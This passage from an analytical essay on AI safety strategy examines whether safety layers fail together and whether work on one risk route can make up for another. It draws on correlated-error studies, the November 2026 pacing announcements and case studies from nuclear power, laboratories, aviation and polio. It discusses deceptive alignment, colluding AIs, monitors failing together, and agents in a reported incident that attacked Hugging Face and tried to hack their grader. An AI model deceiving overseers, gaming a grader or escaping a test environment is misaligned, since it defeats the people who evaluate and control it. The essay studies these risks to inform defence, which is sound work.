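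Dung and Mai check each technique against seven *failure modes*, conditions under which it has a non-negligible chance of failing. Four of them need explanation. A high "safety tax" means the technique is so expensive, or reduces performance so much, that developers may not use it. Deceptive alignment means a model pretends to share human goals. Emergent misalignment is bad behavior in many areas that results from training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code. Dangerous generalization means good behavior learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai judge the technique prone to that failure.

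| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High safety tax | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | yes | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
| Deceptive alignment early in training | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Collusion between AIs | no | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
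| Emergent misalignment | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging a task is as hard as doing it | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dangerous generalization | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same weaknesses, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. All three are cheap and build on the same standard sequence of training steps. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of the shared weaknesses but cost a lot, so Dung and Mai expect that commercial laboratories won't use them and suggest public funding. For laboratories, they see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one weakness, dangerous generalization. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or can be built into the usual training process.

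The table records the judgment of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and some entries are shaky. For instance, their text says iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. A shared "yes" also doesn't show how likely two techniques are to fail together. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so their results don't show whether training and monitoring fail together, which matters most for the layers developers now use. The results do show fairly convincingly that a developer who uses RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization together shouldn't count them as three independent layers.

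Dung and Mai also recommend that research often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. For example, suppose the existing safeguard fails 20% of the time. Adding one that fails 10% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, leaves a 10% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing one, leaves a 6% chance.

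### How much overlap do experiments find?

In *N-version programming*, a software engineering method, separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, who worked without contact on a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

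In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 programs, written by different agents and models in three programming languages, on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification given to every agent.

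Voting still cut failures by about two-thirds. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs and a group of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed on less than one input in a million. A developer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs but would have greatly overestimated how safe the result was.

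Shared errors between AI models matter for safety because developers use one model to check another and may count the checker as a separate layer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges.

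Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same thing. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the failures are independent, only the first term remains. In tests of whether pairs of models would accept false statements, the correlation for the models' text answers was about 0.25. With that correlation, layers that fail 30% and 20% of the time would both fail 10.6% of the time, almost the same as with the 5% shared event. The tests used factual claims, so the correlation between real safeguards could be quite different, but the 5% in the example doesn't seem too high.

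Gorbett and colleagues found that using a model from another family as the checker lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they judged models by their internal activity instead of their text. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the activity. In the misuse example, the same drop in correlation would cut the route's risk from 12.6% to 10.8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing the failure rate of refusal training from 30% to 20% would cut the risk to 9.8%. A developer choosing a second model as a monitor should therefore consider how often it makes mistakes as well as who built it.

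## Must every AI route be blocked, or can work on one make up for another?

Under both the product rule and the weakest-link rule, if one route is certain to end in catastrophe, the overall chance of survival is zero, however safe the other routes are. Many people who work on AI safety still expect one kind of work to make up for a lack of another. For instance, some hope that well-behaved AI systems will help catch terrorists, or that slower development will give everyone time to catch up. Others think that each route needs its own specialists and money.

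The two groups are partly addressing different questions. If a catastrophe on any one route would be fatal, the world has to avoid catastrophe on every route. But each route doesn't necessarily need its own work, because a single measure may prevent catastrophe on several routes, and some routes may be fairly safe without much help. In practice, the groups disagree about how often either of these is true.

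### From the sum to the minimum

Economists have a formula that covers the whole range from perfect substitution to none. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, apply it to people who each contribute to a public good. For the survival probabilities of two routes, with equal weights, it becomes

G = (½s₁^k + ½s₂^k)^(1/k)

G is a kind of average of s₁ and s₂, and the exponent k determines how far the better route can make up for the worse one. At k = 1, G is the ordinary average, which ranks situations as the sum does. Lowering k gives the worse route more influence. As k approaches 0, G approaches the geometric mean (the square root of s₁ × s₂). At k = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as k falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Above k = 1 the better route has more influence, and as k rises towards infinity only the better route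 counts, as in Hirshleifer's "best shot".

Economists usually describe the same range with the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − k), which is infinite for the sum and zero for the minimum. The table shows the results when one route has a survival probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

| Rule | k | Elasticity | Overall level G | Value of a point on the worse route, compared with the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
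| Sum (ordinary average) | 1 | infinite | 0.50 | the same |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 times |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 16 times |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 0.20 | only the worse route counts |

The last column comes from the slope of the formula. A small gain on the worse route is worth (0.8/0.2)^(1 − k) times as much as the same gain on the better one.

Suppose the worse route falls from 0.2 to 0.18. Under the sum, raising the better route from 0.8 to 0.82 makes up for the loss. Under the geometric mean, the better route has to rise to about 0.89. Under the harmonic mean, no improvement to the better route is enough, because even making it perfectly safe would leave the overall level at 0.305, below the original 0.32.

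The product rule and the geometric mean always rank situations in the same order of safety, though they give different numbers. For 0.8 and 0.2, the product is 0.16 and the geometric mean is its square root, 0.4. Anyone who accepts that the routes are independent and that each catastrophe would be fatal is therefore committed to k = 0, the geometric mean.

That still leaves open how a project affects the survival probabilities. An alignment grant might raise s₁ alone, or it might also raise or lower s₂. If most projects raise several probabilities at once, money spent on one route can largely replace money spent on another, even though the world still has to survive both. Most arguments about whether AI routes are "really" weakest links are about these side effects, and only a few are about k.

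### The case that each route needs its own work

An aligned system can still do great harm if its users want it to. Casper's *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* defines alignment as AI systems serving the goals of whoever operates them. Alignment in this sense is enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if complex effects across society don't cause a catastrophe. Casper doubts both conditions and compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, whether that is making electricity or destroying cities. That technical problem is nearly solved, but the danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons.

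The comparison is a good argument against the idea that alignment alone would be enough, but it doesn't support the idea that alignment is unnecessary, which Casper also comes close to holding. In the discussion below the essay, Casper says that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment, because a catastrophe would probably come from somebody who ignored the best safety practices of the time. This claim that the bottleneck lies elsewhere was easier to defend in early 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which he runs and which makes the Claude models.

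Good rules alone can't align a system. A law requiring every developer to use the best available technique achieves little if that technique doesn't work. One commenter on Casper's essay argues that to avoid extinction from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, humanity must either never build it, or both find adequate safety practices and make sure the relevant parties follow them.

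Let n be the chance that nobody ever builds such a system, m the chance that adequate methods exist in time, and u the chance that developers use them. If the three are independent,

S = 1 − (1 − n)(1 − m × u)

With invented values of n = 0.1 and m = u = 0.5, the chance of survival is 32.5%. Raising m, the chance of having good methods, by ten percentage points adds 4.5 points. It would add 8.1 if developers were more likely to use those methods (u = 0.9), but only 2 if a lasting decision not to build were more likely (n = 0.6), because the methods would often not be needed. So methods and their adoption are complements, and a lasting decision not to build is a substitute for both. The commenter thinks all three are very hard and wants separate groups of people to work on each. Developing methods isn't a waste of time just because some developers may not use them, just as inventing stronger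 precautions for studying dangerous viruses wasn't a waste of time even though some laboratories still use weak ones.

The "three pillars" model of AI risk has a similar list: technical alignment research, careful decisions by developers about what to deploy, and coordination between developers. Its author concludes that a strategy aimed at only one pillar is unlikely to be enough. In one of the model's scenarios, everyone dies because a careful developer hears a false report that a rival is about to deploy and releases its own system too early.

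But the model allows more substitution than that conclusion suggests. Success takes 100 points, which can come from the three pillars as 33, 33 and 34 or as 90, 5 and 5. This is the sum rule with a small minimum on each pillar. In another scenario, somebody finds a complete solution to alignment that is so easy to use that even a badly led company in fierce competition adopts it. All three pillars also guard against the deployment of an unaligned system, so they are closer to layers on a single route than to separate routes. The model therefore has little bearing on whether alignment can make up for weak defences against misuse.

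The AI researcher Andrew Critch has complained that almost everyone who worries about existential risk from AI works on alignment, and almost nobody on cooperation between the many people and systems involved. Critch thinks alignment isn't the most valuable work at the margin. A colleague remarked that two fictional accounts of an AI catastrophe each depended on a failure of coordination and a failure of alignment, and would stop being plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. In those stories, alignment and coordination are backups for each other, although Critch's complaint sounds like a claim that both are required. Critch also agreed that for any one person the choice between them matters less than which they find more interesting.

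The strict view is therefore most convincing for misalignment and misuse, and much less so for alignment and coordination, since many catastrophes would happen only if both failed.

### Measures that protect several routes at once

Slower development is the most obvious way to help on every route. In the earlier example, three routes have survival probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the overall probability is 0.09. If a delay removed a tenth of the risk on each route, the three probabilities would rise to 0.91, 0.55 and 0.28, and the overall probability would rise to 0.14, a gain of five percentage points. Three projects that each removed a tenth of the risk on a different route would add 0.1, 0.9 and 3.6 points if each were done alone. Those gains total 4.6 points, slightly less than the gain from the delay, because improvements on different routes are complements.

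Most of that gain comes from the delay's effect on the third route. Without that effect, the gain would be one point instead of five. A measure that acts on several routes won't help much unless the weakest is one of them.

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, argues for slowing down AI development on the grounds that every post-alignment problem must be solved. These are the other existential problems AI may bring even if somebody solves alignment. His incomplete list has eight: misuse, malevolent actors, permanent mass unemployment, a gradual loss of human power, the welfare of AI systems, the treatment of animals, extreme suffering caused by conflict, and moral error. Getting even one of them wrong could be catastrophic. Most research addresses only one, and some of the problems resemble philosophical questions on which people have made very little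 progress in 300 years. Dickens concludes that if AI transforms the world within a decade, research might solve one of the problems but almost certainly not all.

An example with invented numbers shows why this favours broad measures. If each of the eight problems had an independent 50% chance of going well, the chance of all eight going well would be 0.4%. Completely solving two of them would raise this to 1.6%, while raising the chance for each of the eight to 60% would raise it to 1.7%. The more separate problems there are, the more valuable a small improvement on all of them becomes compared with completely solving one or two.

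Dickens considers four broad measures and prefers a pause in frontier AI development, with some hesitation. A global pause is hard to achieve, and a partial one may be worse than none. A pause also might not help, because most people care little about problems such as AI welfare and could ignore them throughout the extra years.

Amodei had a related objection to the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. People had no good answer to what they would do with the time, since models were then so limited that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models and the public needs time to deliberate. Both objections treat time as a complement to work, so a delay does very little for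 a route that nobody is working on. This weakens Dickens's case more than Amodei's. Amodei wants the time mostly for alignment, where skilled people are ready to do thousands of hours of work, while Dickens wants it for problems that, by his own account, AI companies mostly ignore.

Security also helps block several routes. Anyone who copies a trained model's *weights*, the very large set of numbers it consists of, can run it without the developer's filters, so guarding the weights makes misuse harder. It also keeps rival governments from catching up by theft, which may ease the pressure to race, and some of the same controls could stop a misaligned model from copying itself to outside computers. But these measures don't stop a paying customer from tricking the official version into giving dangerous advice.

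### Could aligned AI take care of the rest?

A more ambitious argument for substitution is that aligned AI would solve the remaining problems. One reply to Casper is that people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so institutions will look completely different once systems much smarter than people exist. If so, humanity faces a few critical decades and can then hand over most of the work. Amodei (2026) makes a milder claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

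Whether solving alignment would also solve other AI problems depends largely on what "aligned" means. A system that works out what is right and does it could refuse to help a terrorist, and might well look after animals and other AIs, while a system that does what its operators want will do those things only if they want it to. Most current alignment research aims at something closer to the second kind of system. Dickens points out that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers think it is wrong, so even an AI that knew the correct ethics would have to go against people's wishes to act on that knowledge.

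He also doubts that AI will be good at philosophy soon enough. Nobody knows how to judge the quality of the best philosophical work, so nobody can train a system to produce it the way they train systems to write code. AI would then become good at AI research first and might reach superintelligence before it had answered the moral questions. A commenter replies that human-level AI can solve any problem people can, and that very capable systems will be better at philosophy than people are, even if they remain weaker at it than at other subjects. The commenter is probably right about ability, but that doesn't settle whether the people in charge would ask for the answers or wait for them.

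Another limit is that help from aligned AI can replace present work on a problem only if the problem can wait. Questions about the moral status of AI systems may be able to wait, but screening of DNA orders can't if models that give useful help to a would-be bioterrorist arrive before models that can reliably stop him. The argument also holds only if AI helps defenders more than attackers, which varies by threat. A software company can install a fix on the day an AI finds the flaw, whereas a vaccine that an AI designs in a day still has to reach billions of people.

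Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that luck and modest measures could be enough to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. He put the chance of avoiding one at more than 10%, even if the communities that focus on this risk stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. The modest measures include training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and testing models intensively for hidden faults. If these produced safe systems of roughly human ability, he thought any of three developments could then keep misaligned systems rare. A cheap alignment method might spread everywhere, a clear demonstration of danger might persuade governments to impose strict monitoring, or AI might become so good at closing security holes that people could contain even very capable systems. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one happening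 would be 49%.

Karnofsky's argument is compatible with the product rule, but it challenges the assumption that a route with little work on it must have a survival probability near zero. In his comparison, a bednet full of holes may still help, and the person under it may not catch malaria. On this view, every bit of work on alignment, monitoring or security improves the odds, and work on one route is worthwhile even before another is completely solved.

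But 10% is a lower bound on a guess, and it would be a terrible probability of survival. Karnofsky was also writing only about takeover, so avoiding it by luck would not reduce the risk of misuse. Part of his optimism came from how developers then trained their best models, with very little reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that rewards a system for results. He expected this to get worse, and thought the danger was greater when a system could gain more by deceiving its supervisors. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, as Amodei describes it, tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them.

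### When work on one route makes another worse

Some safety work on one route increases the risk from others. Casper argues that progress in alignment can speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous. A model that reliably follows instructions over a long task is a better product, which helps fund the next model, but it is also more useful to a criminal who gets past its filters.

Under the product rule, even a small side effect of this kind can cancel a large benefit. Suppose the probability of surviving misalignment is 0.8 and the probability of surviving misuse is 0.2, so overall survival is 0.16. If a new technique raises the misalignment figure to 0.9 but lowers the misuse figure by more than 2.2 points, to below 0.178, overall survival falls. By contrast, a technique that raises the misuse figure from 0.2 to 0.3 would still raise overall survival even if it lowered the misalignment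 figure by 26 points. This asymmetry is greater with a lower elasticity, and under the minimum rule any harm to the worse route outweighs any benefit to the better one.

Casper doesn't estimate how large either effect is, and it isn't always obvious whether a technique helps or harms overall. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is alignment work on some definitions, and it directly reduces misuse. Methods for looking inside a model could reveal both a hidden goal and an attempt to deceive its filters. The objection applies best to techniques that make models more useful but no more selective about whom they help.

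Competition between developers can also increase one risk while reducing another. It tempts them to skip precautions, but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement that let two or three companies slow down together might make misalignment less likely but give those companies more power over everyone else. The three pillars model includes the reverse case. Several careful developers form a coalition with a large lead, the United States government breaks it up under competition law, and one of the former partners deploys a dangerous system because it fears another will.

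A safety-minded company that tries to stay at the front faces a similar trade-off. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works better when the company is in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that rivals copy Anthropic but thinks its standard is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, copying that standard would do little to make up for a faster race.

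### The pacing announcements of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for controlling the pace of AI. The plans indicate how far the two companies think one safeguard can replace another.

Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve both the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams working on model capabilities to alignment and related projects. Anthropic therefore has people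 to use the extra time, which answers Amodei's own objection to the 2023 pause.

Separately, Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

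The training delay applies to more than one route, since the same six weeks serve both security and alignment. The hold on release is closer to a strict link, because the public doesn't get a new model until the filters are good enough, however well aligned the model is. This fits Amodei's general view of the risks. He thinks misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, whereas loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back.

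A company can apply a strict rule for release without believing that the world's overall safety depends only on its weakest part. Requiring a pass on every test is also a simple way to stop managers from offsetting a failure on one with a success on another. It is unclear how much time the delay adds. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Even if the delay is genuine, six weeks at one company would barely help legislators or DNA-screening firms. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

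OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). OpenAI argues for the limits on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

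On that reasoning, alignment can't make up for a lack of limits. But OpenAI would loosen the limits as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as people become more capable. Better safeguards would then justify looser limits, which makes the two partial substitutes. It's unclear whether the limits would ever restrict anything, and Downes reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are none.

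### Evidence on how substitutable the routes are

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate an elasticity, but researchers could ask experts for their judgment. They could ask, "If one route is at 0.8 and another is at 0.2, how many points of improvement on the better route would be as good as one point on the worse?" An answer of one corresponds to the sum, four to the geometric mean and sixteen to the harmonic mean. An answer of eight implies an exponent of −0.5. Such a survey would show what experts believe and where they disagree. Their answers might partly reflect side effects, so the questions would have to hold those fixed.

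To measure the side effects directly, a developer could train two versions of a model that differ only in one alignment technique, then test both for unwanted behavior and for how much they help people posing as attackers. If the technique reduces both, some alignment work makes up for weak misuse filters. If the help to attackers stays the same, misuse needs its own work. If the help rises, Casper's worry is correct for that technique, and the size of the rise shows whether the benefit is worth it.

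Investigators of real incidents could add to this by asking which single improvement, if any, would have prevented each one. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have happened if the agents had been better aligned, or if the test environment had been impossible to leave, so alignment and containment look like substitutes in that case. If many incidents could have been prevented only by a combination of measures, that would support the stricter view. But small incidents may differ from catastrophes, especially if a more capable system could defeat containment that holds today's models.

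Anthropic's delay is a chance to learn how much extra time helps. Johnson reports that the company has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access". They could compare its weight security, alignment and misuse filters in November and in January. Improvement on all three would suggest that time helps broadly. If only the areas that received extra staff improved, the staff mattered more than the time, and a longer pause would do little for neglected routes unless someone also paid for work on them.

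Testing the claim that aligned AI will take care of the rest requires a different record, one that compares how much current systems contribute to filters, vaccines and workable agreements with how much they help attackers and speed up the race. The claim is hardest to test for the philosophical problems on Dickens's list, because people often can't check the results as they can for practical problems.

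## Have past safety programmes failed through a neglected route?

Official investigators have studied a failure in each of four fields with large safety programmes: nuclear power, animal disease laboratories, airlines and the campaign against polio. In each case, people had worked hard on one danger and the harm came from another. The weakest-link argument predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it from hindsight alone, because after a failure the route it took nearly always looks neglected.

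### Three Mile Island

In the 1970s, American reactor engineers worried most about a break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water. Such a break leaves no time for people to act, so the engineers built automatic emergency cooling with backup equipment. In 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that regulators and the industry had studied large breaks "extensively and diligently" and had come to think that a plant able to survive one needed little analysis of lesser accidents.

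Safety analysts neglected small leaks and the operators who would have to deal with them. One senior regulator told the Commission that analysts had left operators out of their calculations to be cautious, because they assumed operators could only improve matters. In effect, they treated operators as a spare layer of protection, even though operators can also turn off the other layers.

Several people had warned of this. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. No serious harm followed, because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. According to the President's Commission, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power the incident might well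 have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another power company also pointed out the danger more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. Nobody passed these warnings on to the companies running the reactors.

On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. The emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators feared that the system was filling up with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak went on for more than two hours and much of the core overheated. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the cooling alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

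About half the fuel melted, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. Other layers of protection held, and only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling circuit. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects. Afterwards the NRC tightened its oversight, and the industry made sweeping changes to operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment for its operators.

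The most important warning for dividing a budget came from a 1974 government study, which found that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could have the same consequences. The Commission thought that, given the study's figures and the more than 400 reactor-years American reactors had already run, people should have expected an accident like this one. If small-leak accidents were ten times as likely as large-break ones (an invented ratio), eliminating every large-break accident would have removed only an eleventh of the combined risk.

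### The drains at Pirbright

Two laboratories at the Pirbright site in Surrey worked with live foot-and-mouth virus, one belonging to the government's Institute for Animal Health and the other to the drug company Merial. Foot-and-mouth spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep, so laboratories handle the virus under high containment, with strict controls on what leaves the building. Merial treated its waste water before sending it to the Institute's plant for final treatment.

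The pipes in between were in poor repair. The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth* reports that tree roots had pierced them and manhole covers didn't seal properly. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, Channel 4 News obtained a July 2004 letter in which Merial described the problems to Defra, the government department responsible for farming. Merial and the Institute were in a long dispute over who should pay for the repairs.

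Foot-and-mouth disease broke out in the summer of 2007, and a committee of MPs later concluded that the outbreak "almost certainly" began at the site (Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, *Sixth Report*). The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, judged it likely that live virus had entered the drains from Merial's buildings, but couldn't say for certain which laboratory was responsible (Farmers Weekly, *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published*, 2007). Contaminated water probably leaked into the soil, and heavy rain brought the virus to the surface. Contractors' lorries then probably carried contaminated soil off the site between 20 and 25 July. The disease appeared on two farms near Guildford in early August, and officials had hundreds of animals killed.

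Brian Spratt, who led an independent review, called inspection and record-keeping at the site "complacent". The Health and Safety Executive later took over the inspection of such laboratories from Defra.

The drains were a neglected route, but a leaking pipe alone wouldn't have caused the outbreak. Live virus also had to survive Merial's treatment, and lorries had to drive through the soil and leave without proper cleaning. Better work on any one of these would probably have prevented the outbreak. Like the misuse safeguards described earlier, the route had several layers of protection, all of them weak.

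### Cockpit doors before and after September 2001

In the 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, worried more about bombs than about hijackers. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, gives three reasons. Nobody had hijacked a domestic flight for a decade, airliners seemed more vulnerable to explosives than to guns, and bombs seemed deadlier. A presidential commission on aviation security took much the same view in 1997.

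On paper there were four layers against hijackers: intelligence, checks on passengers' names, checkpoint screening and security on board. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000. When a computer program flagged a passenger as risky, staff only checked that passenger's suitcases for explosives. Checkpoints allowed knives with blades under four inches. The 33 air marshals didn't guard domestic flights. Crews had learned to do what hijackers asked, land safely and leave the rest to the police, because past hijackers had wanted to negotiate. These layers were likely to fail together because most depended on the same assumption about what an attacker would want.

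In August 1999 the FAA's own intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*. The analysts judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. On 11 September 2001, hijackers boarded four aircraft at three airports, and the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

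After the attacks, international rules required large airliners to have cockpit doors that could resist bullets, grenade fragments and forced entry. Stronger doors alone would probably have made little difference before then. Early in 2001 the head of the pilots' union's security committee said that if a hijacker had a noose around a flight attendant's neck, he would open the door however strong it was. Rules from the 1960s required crews to keep the door locked in flight, which they didn't always do, but crews were also trained to give in to a hijacker's demands. Airlines lacked two complementary measures: a strong door and an instruction to keep it shut whatever a hijacker threatened.

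The doors also helped cause a different kind of disaster. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. Less than half a minute later, according to the French air accident investigators' report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), the co-pilot changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and ignored the buzzer, the interphone and air traffic control. The recorder picked up violent blows on the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

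Regulators had assumed that danger would come from outside the cockpit and hadn't fully considered a threat from inside, though there had been warnings. The BEA lists five airliner crashes between 1982 and 1999, with 390 deaths in total, that a pilot caused or may have caused. In November 2013 a captain alone in the cockpit flew an airliner into the ground in Namibia while somebody knocked on the door, and 33 people died.

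Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. Investigators also recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, and clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality. But they didn't recommend changing the doors, because they considered terrorism the greater threat and said a door couldn't protect against threats from both sides.

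They were probably right to leave the doors unchanged. The crashes in Namibia and France killed 183 people, about 6% of the number who died in the September 2001 attacks. Even if the doors were to blame for all 183 deaths, they saved lives on balance provided they cut the chance of another attack on that scale by more than about 6 percentage points. An open door would not have guaranteed a rescue either. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit and tried to pull up, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down and the plane crashed into the sea.

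### The polio vaccine switch

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which in rare cases regains the ability to paralyse and spreads among people who aren't immune. The usual vaccine had one component for each of the three types of polio. The type 2 component caused more than 90% of the cases in these vaccine-derived outbreaks, according to *OPV Cessation* by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). Wild type 2 virus had last appeared in 1999. So, within two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine without type 2.

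The switch guarded against new outbreaks from routine vaccination. It also left fewer and fewer children immune to type 2, so health workers had to stop any remaining outbreak quickly, and this part of the work was neglected. In *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, a review commissioned by the GPEI, Molodecky and Sutter (2024) blame the failure mainly on outbreak responses that were too small, too late and of poor quality.

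The planners knew about the danger and had made it a condition of the switch that every country using the oral vaccine first introduce an injected vaccine, made from killed virus, to protect children from paralysis. They went ahead with the switch even though they had secured only about half the doses they needed. Surveys in 2015 had also found gaps in immunity in high-risk areas. For emergencies, the planners had first wanted 750 million doses of an oral vaccine against type 2 alone, but they settled for 519 million. They expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that. The number of outbreaks from vaccine used before the switch was close to the forecast, but the planners had assumed that health workers would end them.

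Health workers stopped polio outbreaks in Pakistan and Syria with large vaccination campaigns, but they didn't stop them in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Cases rose from 84 in the third year to 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. As the emergency vaccine ran low, health workers vaccinated smaller areas, and the virus spread beyond them. The emergency vaccine also contained live type 2 virus, so a campaign against one outbreak could start another. Of the 26 separate strains that emerged in the Congo in eight years, 22 came from vaccine used in that country.

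By 2024 vaccine-derived type 2 virus had paralysed more than 3,300 children, compared with 318 cases between January 2010 and the switch. Molodecky and Sutter call this a tenfold increase. The period after the switch is longer, so the increase in cases per year is closer to eightfold.

The switch did prevent some paralysis, because the old vaccine also directly paralysed 200 to 400 people a year. The GPEI attributes up to 38% of those cases to type 2. If both kinds of harm had continued at their earlier rates, the old vaccine would have caused roughly 1,000 to 1,600 type 2 cases in those eight years. On this rough estimate, the switch still left about 1,700 to 2,300 more people paralysed.

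In 2021 health workers began using a more stable type 2 vaccine, but it has also produced at least 15 new strains. Before the GPEI withdraws the remaining oral vaccines, Molodecky and Sutter want it to show that it can end outbreaks within six months and to define what would count as failure. They also want it to keep making vaccine so that it can reverse the withdrawal. They think the preparation will take at least five years.

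### What hindsight does to the evidence

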